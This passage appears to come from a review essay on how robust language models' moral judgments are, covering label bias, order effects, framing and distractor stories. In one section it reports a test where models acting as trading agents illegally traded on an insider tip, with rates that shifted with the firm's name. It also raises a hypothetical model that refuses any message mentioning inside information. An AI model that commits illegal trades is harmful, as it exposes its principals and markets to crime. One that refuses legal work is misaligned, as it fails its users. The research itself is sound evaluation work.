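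Sonnet 4.5 did not answer like someone who neither approves nor disapproves of an act. Such a person could honestly answer "no" twice, but would also decline both times when the answers are letters. With letters, Sonnet 4.5's pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because many replies did not follow the answer format. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched yes/no answers were complete, and the letter test covers 11 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis.

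GPT-5.6-Luna, also run without reasoning, would pass the ordinary comparison. Its apparent bias was −0.08, so its rates of "yes" added up to 92%. When letters stood for the answers, however, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest of any model. Averaged over the dilemmas, it chose the letter for "yes" on 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions, a total of 142%. The pull recurred when other symbols replaced the letters. A yes/no question could hide this pull because the word "yes" always gives the affirmative verdict there, so a pull towards that verdict can cancel a pull away from the word.

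An auditor who only flipped the question would therefore rank Sonnet 4.5 last and Luna among the best. But Luna's hidden bias depends on wording. Huang repeated the test with pairs that recast the whole question, such as "Should Dana read the diary?" and "Should Dana leave the diary shut?" Luna's hidden bias fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and a lean of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" hardly changed (−0.91 to −0.96). Luna's +0.42 may therefore be specific to the first way of forming opposite questions, while Sonnet 4.5's bias seems more general.

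### What reasoning changes

Reasoning helped some models a great deal. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero, and at Claude Opus 5's maximum setting, all its biases were small. In other models, reasoning reduced one bias but left another. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's lean towards the last option nearly disappeared (−0.13 to −0.02), but Huang detected no change in its lean towards a word. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while its hidden pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Measuring only the apparent bias would have missed this improvement.

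Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. When Huang allowed it 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" means little unless the experimenter reports how much the model reasoned.

### Labels and order in other tests

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested older and mostly smaller models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and one of two groups must die. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices and between 36% and 53% of the choices made by three smaller models. The comparison doesn't include a measure of how often choices change when the prompt stays the same. However, adding two vertical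 bars between parts of the prompt changed only 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, so such random variation can explain at most about half of the 20%.

Label bias can also make a model appear to have moral preferences it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study by Takemoto had distributed the options unevenly between the answer labels. In choices between people and pets, saving the pets was "Case 1" about three times as often as saving the people. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to value pets above people. It would also seem to prefer saving more lives to fewer, because that option was usually "Case 1" too. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options across the labels, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

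The paper concludes that the models could not reason about moral dilemmas, but its results for Llama 3.1 70B are more mixed. For about 1,000 cases on each topic, it compares the model's original choice with its two choices after a small rewording, one for each label style. A case counts as a flip unless all three choices agree, so choosing at random between two answers would produce a flip rate of 75%.

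| What distinguishes the two groups | Average flip rate for Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More lives or fewer | 22% |
| Higher or lower social status | 45% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Female or male | 70% |

The model was fairly steady on the comparisons that most people think matter, and close to random on sex, which is arguably no reason to save either group. A forced choice between two equally good options has to depend on something irrelevant, so the 70% figure for sex is weak evidence of bad moral reasoning. The 16% figure for people and pets is more worrying, because a label should never outweigh the difference between a person and a pet.

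Order effects don't always go in the same direction. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view openly, but towards the last option by 23 points in a yes/no format. Researchers also disagree about whether the letter or the position has the larger effect. *GYROval* cites evidence from 43 models of a lean towards "A" that persisted when the options were in random order.

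Some tests find little effect. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict, each with ten possible answers, and found that an answer's position had a negligible influence on which culture's answer they chose. But it pooled the models' results, so opposite leans in different models could have cancelled out. As *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes, order and wording also shift human moral judgments, and researchers have not settled whether they shift models' judgments more. That paper presented every pair of cases in both orders, but this does not remove a constant lean from the answer that any one user receives.

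### Adding the word "not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, audited 23 models on 14 dilemmas. In one of them, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
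- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the positive proposals and disagreement with the negative ones as endorsements of the robbery. They scored each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four proposals. The gap averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B. It was 0.20 for GPT-5.1, 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing sampling randomness did not shrink the gap in the models they retested.

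These scores overstate the effect of the word "not". The two longer proposals also mention the daughter, so they change more than polarity, and taking the highest and lowest of four rates adds some noise. Comparing the two short proposals isolates the effect better.

| Models | Endorsement rate, "should" | Endorsement rate, "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 29% | 80% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 40% |
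| Chinese commercial models | 31% | 27% |

The small models mostly answered "disagree" to both wordings. Before conversion, they disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time. The conversion counts disagreeing with "should not" as favouring the action, so the 80% seems to show that telling the models not to do something makes them favour it. Sonnet 4.5 similarly answered "no" to both of Huang's questions. Elkins and Chun suggest that the models respond to "rob the store" and miss the "not", but a lean towards the word "disagree" would produce the same totals.

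A companion audit of 16 models supports the view that the answer format causes much of the effect. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had two people read 198 full responses. The conversion rule had labelled 102 of these as endorsements, but the readers rejected 39 of them, including 25 in which the model's explanation opposed the act. For example, a model might disagree with "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. When the readers' labels were weighted to represent all the responses, endorsement fell from 34% for "should" to 26% for "should not", a much smaller change than the small models' apparent jump and in the opposite direction.

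Someone who thinks an act is permissible but optional can reject both "should" and "should not" without contradiction. The readers found that only one of the 198 responses took that position, so it can't explain the pattern. However, the explanations are imperfect evidence of the model's judgment because each model had to give its decision before its reasons. An explanation that contradicts the decision might express the judgment that the decision failed to convey, or the model might have reached a new judgment while writing it.

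### Wording and insider trading

Some changes have nothing to do with answer words or labels. In a test of seven models available in 2025, each model acted as a trading agent for a firm facing bankruptcy and received a tip about an unannounced merger. The experimenters measured whether the model illegally traded on the tip, so there was no "yes" or "A" for it to favour. They wrote 36 variations of the scenario, with different names, punctuation, formatting and wording, and ran each one 300 times.

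Llama 3.3 70B's rate of insider trading varied by 88.7 percentage points between the versions. Changing only the firm's name made a large difference.

| Name of the firm | Runs in which Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43% |
| Granite Capital | 53% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88% |

With 300 runs of each version, a gap of more than about 8 points between two names would rarely arise by chance. The name "Phoenix" doesn't justify breaking the law, even if it might suggest a company recovering from failure. DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B also varied widely. Formatting and wording significantly affected all four models, and wording tended to have the larger effect.

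Some of the complete rewrites altered the scenario more than a change of name would. In the original, the stock "will skyrocket", while in one rewrite it "should jump significantly", which is a smaller and less certain gain. A model that responded to this difference would be responding to the stakes, although the difference seems unlikely to explain such large swings.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 did not trade on the tip in any version. They passed this test of invariance, but a model that refuses whenever a message mentions inside information would pass it too. To detect such a model, an experimenter could add a version in which the company has already announced the merger, so that trading is legal.

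### Unstable judgment or faulty readout

If yes/no questions distort a model's otherwise stable judgment, other ways of asking should produce similar answers. Huang found that they largely do. In each of the 21 settings with free-text data, he correlated the models' ratings of each act with the decisions they stated in free text across the dilemmas, and the median correlation was 0.87. Of the free-text replies, 97.5% committed to one course of action. The ratings also varied little when he changed the scale or the wording of the rating question. A model's stance typically shifted by about 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with biases of up to 0.91 in the yes/no answers.

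The agreement extends to unusual views. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial option at +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. The answer format didn't produce this verdict. The model gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it also chose the sacrifice when answering in its own words.

This is good evidence that many of the recent models' changed answers come from the readout, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are stable in general. A correlation across dilemmas can be high even if the methods give different verdicts on a few close cases. Huang also kept the text of each story fixed, so his results apply only to changes in the question. The insider-trading test changed the story's wording, and four models' decisions were unstable. That test used no answer codes, so a fault in the readout can't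 explain why the firm's name affected decisions.

The smallest models' answers may reflect little judgment. Oh and Demberg included easy cases in which the car could either kill people or swerve and spare everyone. Llama 2 7B chose correctly 90% of the time on average when the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but only 51% of the time, about chance, when they were labeled with letters. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score only from 99% to 94%. So Llama 2 7B's changed answers to hard dilemmas may reflect trouble with the task itself, while the larger model could usually do the task when the answer was obvious.

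Both kinds of change fail the invariance half of the two-part test, because neither the letter labelling an answer nor a firm's name is a moral reason. When someone uses a model's yes/no answer to approve or block an action, the distorted answer also decides whether the action goes ahead. If the answer format causes the change, a developer can ask for a decision in free text and have a second model classify it, but this won't help if the model's decision depends on the firm's name.

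A faulty way of measuring verdicts can also hide a model's sensitivity to a morally relevant feature. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning would probably answer "no" to "Do you approve of Dana reading the diary?" whether or not the flatmate had given permission. An experimenter who asked only that question might conclude that the model ignores consent, even if permission would have changed its ratings and free-text advice in the right direction.

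## Changes caused by framing, narration and irrelevant detail

Changes to how someone tells a story are harder to classify as morally relevant or irrelevant than changes to answer labels or option order. Researchers call many of them "framing", but the word covers at least four kinds of change, only one of which is plainly irrelevant to the verdict.

### Four things called framing

In the strictest sense, framing is a choice between equivalent descriptions. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) traces the term to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that the way options are described can affect people's choices even when the relevant information stays the same. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a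 two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. If the description says instead that 400 people will die under the first programme, most people choose the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. McDonald and colleagues (2021) call this *valence framing*, because one description mentions the good outcome (lives saved) and the other the bad one (lives lost).

Dana's story can illustrate all four kinds.

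| What changes | First version | Second version | Should the verdict stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Dana read 10 of the diary's 50 pages | Dana left 40 of the diary's 50 pages unread | Yes |
| Emphasis | The story dwells on Dana's worry | The story has the same facts but dwells on the flatmate's privacy | Yes, if the reader notices both either way |
| Narrator | "I read my flatmate's diary" | "Dana read her flatmate's diary" | Yes, if both accounts are equally trustworthy |
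| Surroundings | The story stands alone | An unrelated story comes first | Yes, if nothing connects the two |

The wording of a question can change the emphasis even when the story stays the same. In an experiment described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers and can divert it onto a path where a fisherman is swimming. The experimenters asked about his choice either as saving people, which draws attention to the five, or as killing someone, which draws attention to the fisherman. A change of emphasis might correct an oversight, as it did for Murdoch's mother-in-law. But a reader who has already weighed both the five and the fisherman shouldn't change the verdict because the question mentions only one of them.

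### Retelling real quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested several of these changes at once. They collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 in which Reddit users asked whether they had behaved badly, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter each post in 11 ways. Four models then gave about 129,000 verdicts on who was at fault. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

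| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a changed point of view | Flips after persuasive cues | Originals with non-unanimous verdicts in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

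The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about unusually warm weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the resulting 7.5% of flips as noise because it is close to the 8.3% in the last column. However, that column counts cases in which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip compares one new run with the majority of three. Suppose a model is choosing between two verdicts and returns the less common one with probability $q$. Then

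$$\frac{P(\text{new run differs from the majority})}{P(\text{three runs are not unanimous})} = \frac{1 + 4q(1-q)}{3}$$

which lies between one third and two thirds. A fairer noise floor would therefore be somewhere around 3% to 5.5%, so the surface edits probably did cause a few flips. Some of those may even be legitimate, since a deleted sentence can contain something relevant.

Changing the point of view caused far more flips than noise can explain, but it isn't clear that the change of narrator was the reason. The third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version still flipped 21.3%, though it kept the narrator and mainly removed the forum's own vocabulary. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?", where AITA stands for "Am I the asshole?", became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"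 The instructions to the models also changed to suit each format. Since most of the effect appeared without a new narrator, the six-point gap between the two versions is a better estimate of the narrator's effect than the full 27.3%.

### Whether a first-person account deserves a different verdict

It can be reasonable to judge a first-person account differently. Dana has an interest in how her story sounds and decides what to leave out, and her flatmate cannot correct her.

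Suppose the story mentions that the flatmate had seemed low for weeks, and that a reader would otherwise have given this a 50% chance of being true. A neutral witness might mention it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Dana might also mention it 90% of the time if it were true, but 50% of the time if it were false, because it helps her case. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{witness mentions it}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{true} \mid \text{Dana mentions it}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

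The same sentence is weaker evidence when Dana says it, so a verdict that depends on it could rightly be harsher. The people who wrote the Reddit posts were also describing their own quarrels, usually without a reply from the other side.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that after both kinds of retelling, verdicts that blamed one party became rarer, and verdicts that blamed both or neither became more common. Distrust of self-serving narrators can't be the whole explanation. If it were, retelling a post in the third person should generally help the main character, whose side of the story now seems to come from someone else. But a change from "the other party is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" makes things worse for the main character.

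A fairer test would say in both versions that a mediator had spoken to Dana and her flatmate and confirmed every detail. If the models were discounting Dana's account because she had a stake in the dispute, the gap between the verdicts on the two versions should shrink. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings may also have changed how much control the main character seemed to have, how prominent the intentions were, and how distant the people seemed.

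In *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, made choices as android characters in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Three quarters of the models made significantly different choices in the full scenes, with pictures and dialogue, than in a text-only abstraction of the same kind of dilemma. The full scenes contain much more information, so the shift could have several causes, and people disagree about whether vividness itself should count as morally relevant.

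### What narrators add about themselves

The persuasive cues in the Reddit experiment were short additions meant to push the blame one way or the other. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, or something similar, moved verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator, the largest shift of any cue. Part of this shift may be legitimate, because such opinions are some evidence, particularly if they come from friends who know things the post leaves out.

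Adding self-justification raised the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a model that simply told narrators what they wanted to hear would have blamed them less often. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety, and he ended by asking whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After an edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

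His confidence afterwards can't change whether it was wrong to question her earlier. But the edit also removed his doubt, and in another post it removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse might reasonably affect how much someone is to blame overall, even if it doesn't change whether the act was wrong. The forum's labels combine these two judgments, so the experiment can't separate them.

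### How much the way of asking matters

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions on a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts. The models had to give a verdict before explaining it, explain before giving a verdict, or follow the same instructions from the *system message*, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. Verdicts under these three formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. On 100 unaltered posts, moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, so consistency on repeated runs does not protect a model against this kind of change.

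The paper concludes that the way of asking matters more than anything else it tested, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the way of asking was tested on a smaller sample with equal numbers of the four kinds of blame verdict. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party alone, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of less stable verdicts, which would raise the flip rate for any change.

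Removing the structure had a larger effect. When the models received only the post and replied freely, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The share fell partly because 21% of the free replies contained no verdict, and many of the others offered support and practical advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel without requesting a verdict will probably get a gentler answer than one would expect from a benchmark.

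### Unpleasant stories before a dilemma

Unrelated surroundings can affect human behaviour. Experiments have linked the smell of cinnamon rolls to helpfulness and the noise of a lawnmower to unhelpfulness. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in three small models and the much larger GPT-4.1. Before each moral question, they put one of 30 short stories that human readers had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

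One test used 687 easy choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The table shows each model's average probability of choosing the action that follows a common moral rule over one that breaks it.

| Model | No story | After a neutral story | After an unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
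| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline shift of over 30% comes from Llama 3.2 3B. An unpleasant story lowered its probability of following the rule by 30 percentage points, or 31% of its starting value. A neutral story, such as one about brushing one's hair after a party, lowered it by about 20 points. Most of the drop therefore came from adding any story at all, perhaps because the extra text made a model this small worse at answering the question. In Qwen3 4B, the unpleasantness seems to have mattered, since neutral stories did not lower the probability.

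The stories barely changed GPT-4.1's verdicts. Its one-point drop on the easy choices was statistically detectable, but on 680 harder dilemmas no kind of story made a significant difference compared with no story. Its largest shift in the study was on a set of everyday acts, where the probability of "It's wrong" rose from 29.0% to 35.5% after neutral stories, so unpleasantness can't explain the shift.

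Shaw and colleagues conclude that unpleasant stories generally make models more disapproving of other people. This fits Qwen3 4B's verdicts on everyday acts, where the probability of "It's wrong" rose from 11.9% to 33.1%. On 250 Reddit quarrels, however, the same model became much more lenient. The probability that it blamed the narrator alone fell from 48.5% to 12.4% after unpleasant stories, and to 22.1% after neutral ones. The irrelevant stories changed the model's verdicts, but did not consistently make it more disapproving.

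The wording of the easy choices may also have contributed. The story described what had happened to "you", the dilemma began with "Later", and the question was what "you" would do. A reader could take this as a request to predict how a person would behave after an unpleasant experience. One of Qwen3 4B's reasoning traces follows this reading and includes the suggestion that a messy roommate might have left the user in a bad mood. If this reading affected the answers, some of the shift reflects a prediction of human behavior rather than a moral verdict.

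Reasoning made Qwen3 4B less susceptible to unpleasant stories. On 50 of the easy choices, the stories lowered its probability of following the rule from 95.5% to 88.0% without reasoning, but only from 99.4% to 98.2% with it. An instruction to ignore irrelevant context greatly reduced the stories' effect in Qwen3 4B, but slightly increased it in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

### Picking out what matters

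A model has to notice the relevant features of a story before it can weigh them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people to list the relevant features of short moral stories, then had other people choose the better of two responses. On 12 published stories, four of the models did better than the lay people and the other two did about as well.

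The second experiment used 12 new stories, with less morally loaded language and with irrelevant details mixed in. This time the assessors rated the responses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 below those of the lay people, and rated GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and professional philosophers about the same as the lay people.

The gaps were modest. Kilov and colleagues scored each respondent in log-odds, with the lay people at zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, so assessors would prefer its list to a lay person's about 41% of the time. The lay responses were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each story. And the two sets of stories differed in more than irrelevant detail, since the models might have seen the published ones in training. The reversal is a good reason to distrust results from stories without irrelevant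 details, but it can't show how much of the difficulty came from those details.

A later study by Kilov and colleagues, which introduced the MORPH-1K benchmark, addresses this by adding clutter to a story and comparing the model's answers before and after. The clutter was an irrelevant detail, an unrelated chat history or one of the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. They tested eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models, set to high reasoning effort, listed the morally relevant features they found.

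To compare two lists, the researchers used a program that turns each feature into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that features with similar meanings get similar vectors. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists from the plain and cluttered versions, the similarity score is

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\cos(a,b)$$

This finds the closest match in $B$ for each feature in $A$ and averages the results. The researchers also calculated it from $B$ to $A$. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists from unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the general content of the list.

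An average like this can stay high even when the model omits an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Dana's story, and after clutter is added it still lists nine of them, with matches of 0.86, but leaves out the flatmate's permission. If the closest remaining match for permission scores 0.60, the average falls only to about 0.83. Comparing the lists with those from unrelated stories is also a weak test. A stricter test would compare them with a noise floor, measured by generating lists repeatedly for the identical story.

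### How both results could be true

The same stories that disrupted Llama 3.2 3B left the feature lists of eight newer models largely intact. The newer models' greater ability probably explains much of this difference. Shaw and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4.1, a more capable model, was almost unaffected. Kilov and colleagues also tested a tiny older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and several of its scores fell to about the level of unrelated stories or lower.

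Size alone is a poor predictor, though. Shaw and colleagues found no consistent trend within the small model families. Unpleasant stories lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of following the rule by 30 points and the 1-billion-parameter version's by only three. The smaller version started at 65%, not far above chance, so there were fewer easy cases it would have got right without the distraction.

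Reasoning probably matters too. The eight newer models could reason at length, while Shaw and colleagues allowed only three tokens for answers to the easy choices.

The studies also measured different things. The newer one compared lists of features, which don't include the features' weights, while the older one measured verdict probabilities. Suppose a model gives Dana's worry a weight of 7 and her flatmate's privacy a weight of 6, and so excuses her. If an unpleasant story lowers the weight of the worry to 5, the verdict reverses, but the model may still list both features in the same words. The verdict probability would then change, but the similarity score would not, so the same model could pass the newer test and fail the older one. Researchers could check this by collecting both feature lists and verdict probabilities from the same models after the same stories, with reasoning switched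 on and off.

### Framing effects in people

People's moral judgments also change with framing, so they are not a stable standard for comparison. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and the *trolley problem*, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. The philosophers showed substantial framing effects, as well as order effects like those in the pair's 2012 experiment. Both effects were no smaller than in academics from other fields. Making the philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects, which were also no smaller among those who reported expertise on these very issues or a stable opinion about them.

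The narrator's position can affect people's judgments too. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that both philosophers and lay people show the *actor-observer bias*, meaning that they judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it.

Philosophers disagree about what such findings imply. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that they show moral intuitions are unreliable. If a new description reverses someone's judgment while the facts stay the same, at least one of the two judgments must be wrong, and the person can't tell which without another reason. Demaree-Cotton replies that intuitions can be imperfectly reliable without being unreliable. She thinks the evidence suggests that most people's judgments would be the same under either description.

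The dispute depends partly on how many people would change their minds, which is hard to measure because most experiments give each description to a different group. Suppose 70% of one group approve of an act, and 50% of another group approve of it when it is described differently. At least 20% of people would then change their verdict with the description, but the figure could be as high as 80%, if 50% would switch from approval to disapproval and 30% would switch the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions, for four types of framing. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

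People given both versions may remember their first answer and try to be consistent. A language model has no such memory between separate sessions, so its flip rate can count changes in both directions. A flip rate of 24% in a model can't be compared directly with a difference of 24 percentage points between two groups of people, because the group difference could conceal many more individual changes.

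Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing would be a problem even if it rarely reversed people's verdicts, because it also changes how strongly they hold them. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (2018), Andow tested the suggestion that people's views about which features matter resist framing better than their verdicts do, which would help defenders of intuition. His experiments found no clear evidence that framing affected those views. If it does not, people may resemble a model whose list of relevant features stays the same while its verdict changes.

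## Responses to stakes, consent and intent

A model could pass every test of wording, order and framing by returning the same verdict on everything. The sensitivity half of the two-part test therefore changes a morally relevant feature and checks how the verdict changes. The verdict can change too little, as when a model condemns Dana just as firmly after her flatmate has said yes. It can change too much, as when a model excuses Dana as completely when the risk of suicide is one in a thousand as when it is one in two. It can also change in the wrong direction, as when a model gives a harsher verdict because of ordinary, uncoerced permission.

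The easiest fault to establish is that a verdict moved in the wrong direction, because people who disagree about how much permission matters can still agree on whether it makes an act more or less acceptable. To show that a verdict moved too little or too far, an experimenter needs either a view about how much the feature should matter or a second change to compare with the first, as in the comparison of the two suicide risks.

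### Why stakes need a series

Suppose the flatmate works in a hospital pharmacy, is on a long flight, and has written in her diary which batch of medicine is contaminated. If one patient would die without that information, almost everyone would say Dana may read the diary, so raising the number to a hundred could hardly make the verdict more lenient. The number of lives can visibly change the verdict only when the objection to the act is much stronger, so dilemmas about killing are a good way to test its effect.

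Moral theories differ on when, if ever, saving more people makes killing one person permissible. Threshold deontologists, for example, think killing one person is wrong even to save several, but becomes permissible once enough lives depend on it.

| View | Kill one to save one | Kill one to save five | Kill one to save a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of survivors matters | No better than doing nothing | Permissible | Permissible |
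| Killing is wrong below a threshold of 50 lives | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Killing is always wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

An experimenter who compared only one life with five would see no change in a model that followed the threshold view, and might wrongly conclude that numbers had no effect on it. A series avoids this mistake. If $w(n)$ is the probability of the verdict "wrong" when the killing saves $n$ people, all three views imply

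$$w(1) \geq w(5) \geq w(100)$$

A model that permits killing one person to save five but forbids it to save a hundred has changed its verdict in the wrong direction under any of the main moral theories. It also helps to include a case with an uncontroversial answer, such as whether to kill ten people to save one.

The way a question is asked can hide a model's sensitivity to stakes. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. Each model rated each sum separately, and the ratings rose much more slowly than the money. Fitting the ratings as proportional to $x^\rho$, where $x$ is the sum, gave values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.37, so a sixtyfold increase in the sum would multiply the rating by between 1.04 and 4.5. These ratings concern money, not lives, but a model might similarly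 give five deaths and a hundred deaths nearly the same rating when rating them separately, and still choose to save the hundred whenever the two appeared side by side.

### Experiments on the number of lives

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both text and images, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote nine dilemmas in eight variants each and used seven ratios of lives saved to lives lost, from 1:10 to 10:1.

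When the dilemmas were presented as text, most of the models became more likely to act as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. Because the experiment used temperature 0, the 0.6 probably means that the model acted in about 60% of the dilemmas, rather than having a 60% chance of acting in each one. A smooth average curve can therefore hide abrupt switches that happen at different ratios in different dilemmas.

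The models responded very differently when they received the same dilemmas as pictures with the text printed inside. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio of people saved to people killed, which is too little change. LLaVA 1.6 34B, which had rarely acted in the text version, acted almost every time, even when acting killed ten people to save one.

Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like fast, intuitive thinking, which overrides deliberation. A simpler explanation is that some of these models are worse at the whole task when it is presented as a picture. They could transcribe the printed text almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that they used it when choosing. Their preferences between other groups, including people and animals, also shrank towards zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent,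 which fits an explanation based on ability.

Evidence on newer models is less detailed. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models about 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision in 84% of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in 88%. Some of the changed decisions may be noise. The rates also don't show whether the models changed their decisions too often or too rarely, which depends on how many of the descriptions gave a good reason to decide differently. Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured the direction of the change and found that stating the benefits of breaking a moral rule made most of its 22 models more willing to break it.

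*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet on twelve scenarios, including a pair that isolates the stakes well. In both versions, a hospital director can take his own son off a ventilator, which will kill him, to help five new COVID-19 patients. The five would otherwise die in the first version, but would survive with painful lung inflammation in the second, so the verdict on removing the son should be much harsher in the second. Both models followed rules in some of the twelve scenarios and favoured the better outcome in others. But the scenarios also differ in who is at risk, how they would die and what the options are, so the overall pattern is weak evidence that stakes caused the switches.

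Researchers have also tested several models on the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas, in which the number of people is one of nine factors. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* summarises each factor by its average effect on the choice. This average can show that a model favours the larger group, but not whether a difference of four lives affects its choice more than a difference of one.

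### What consent should change

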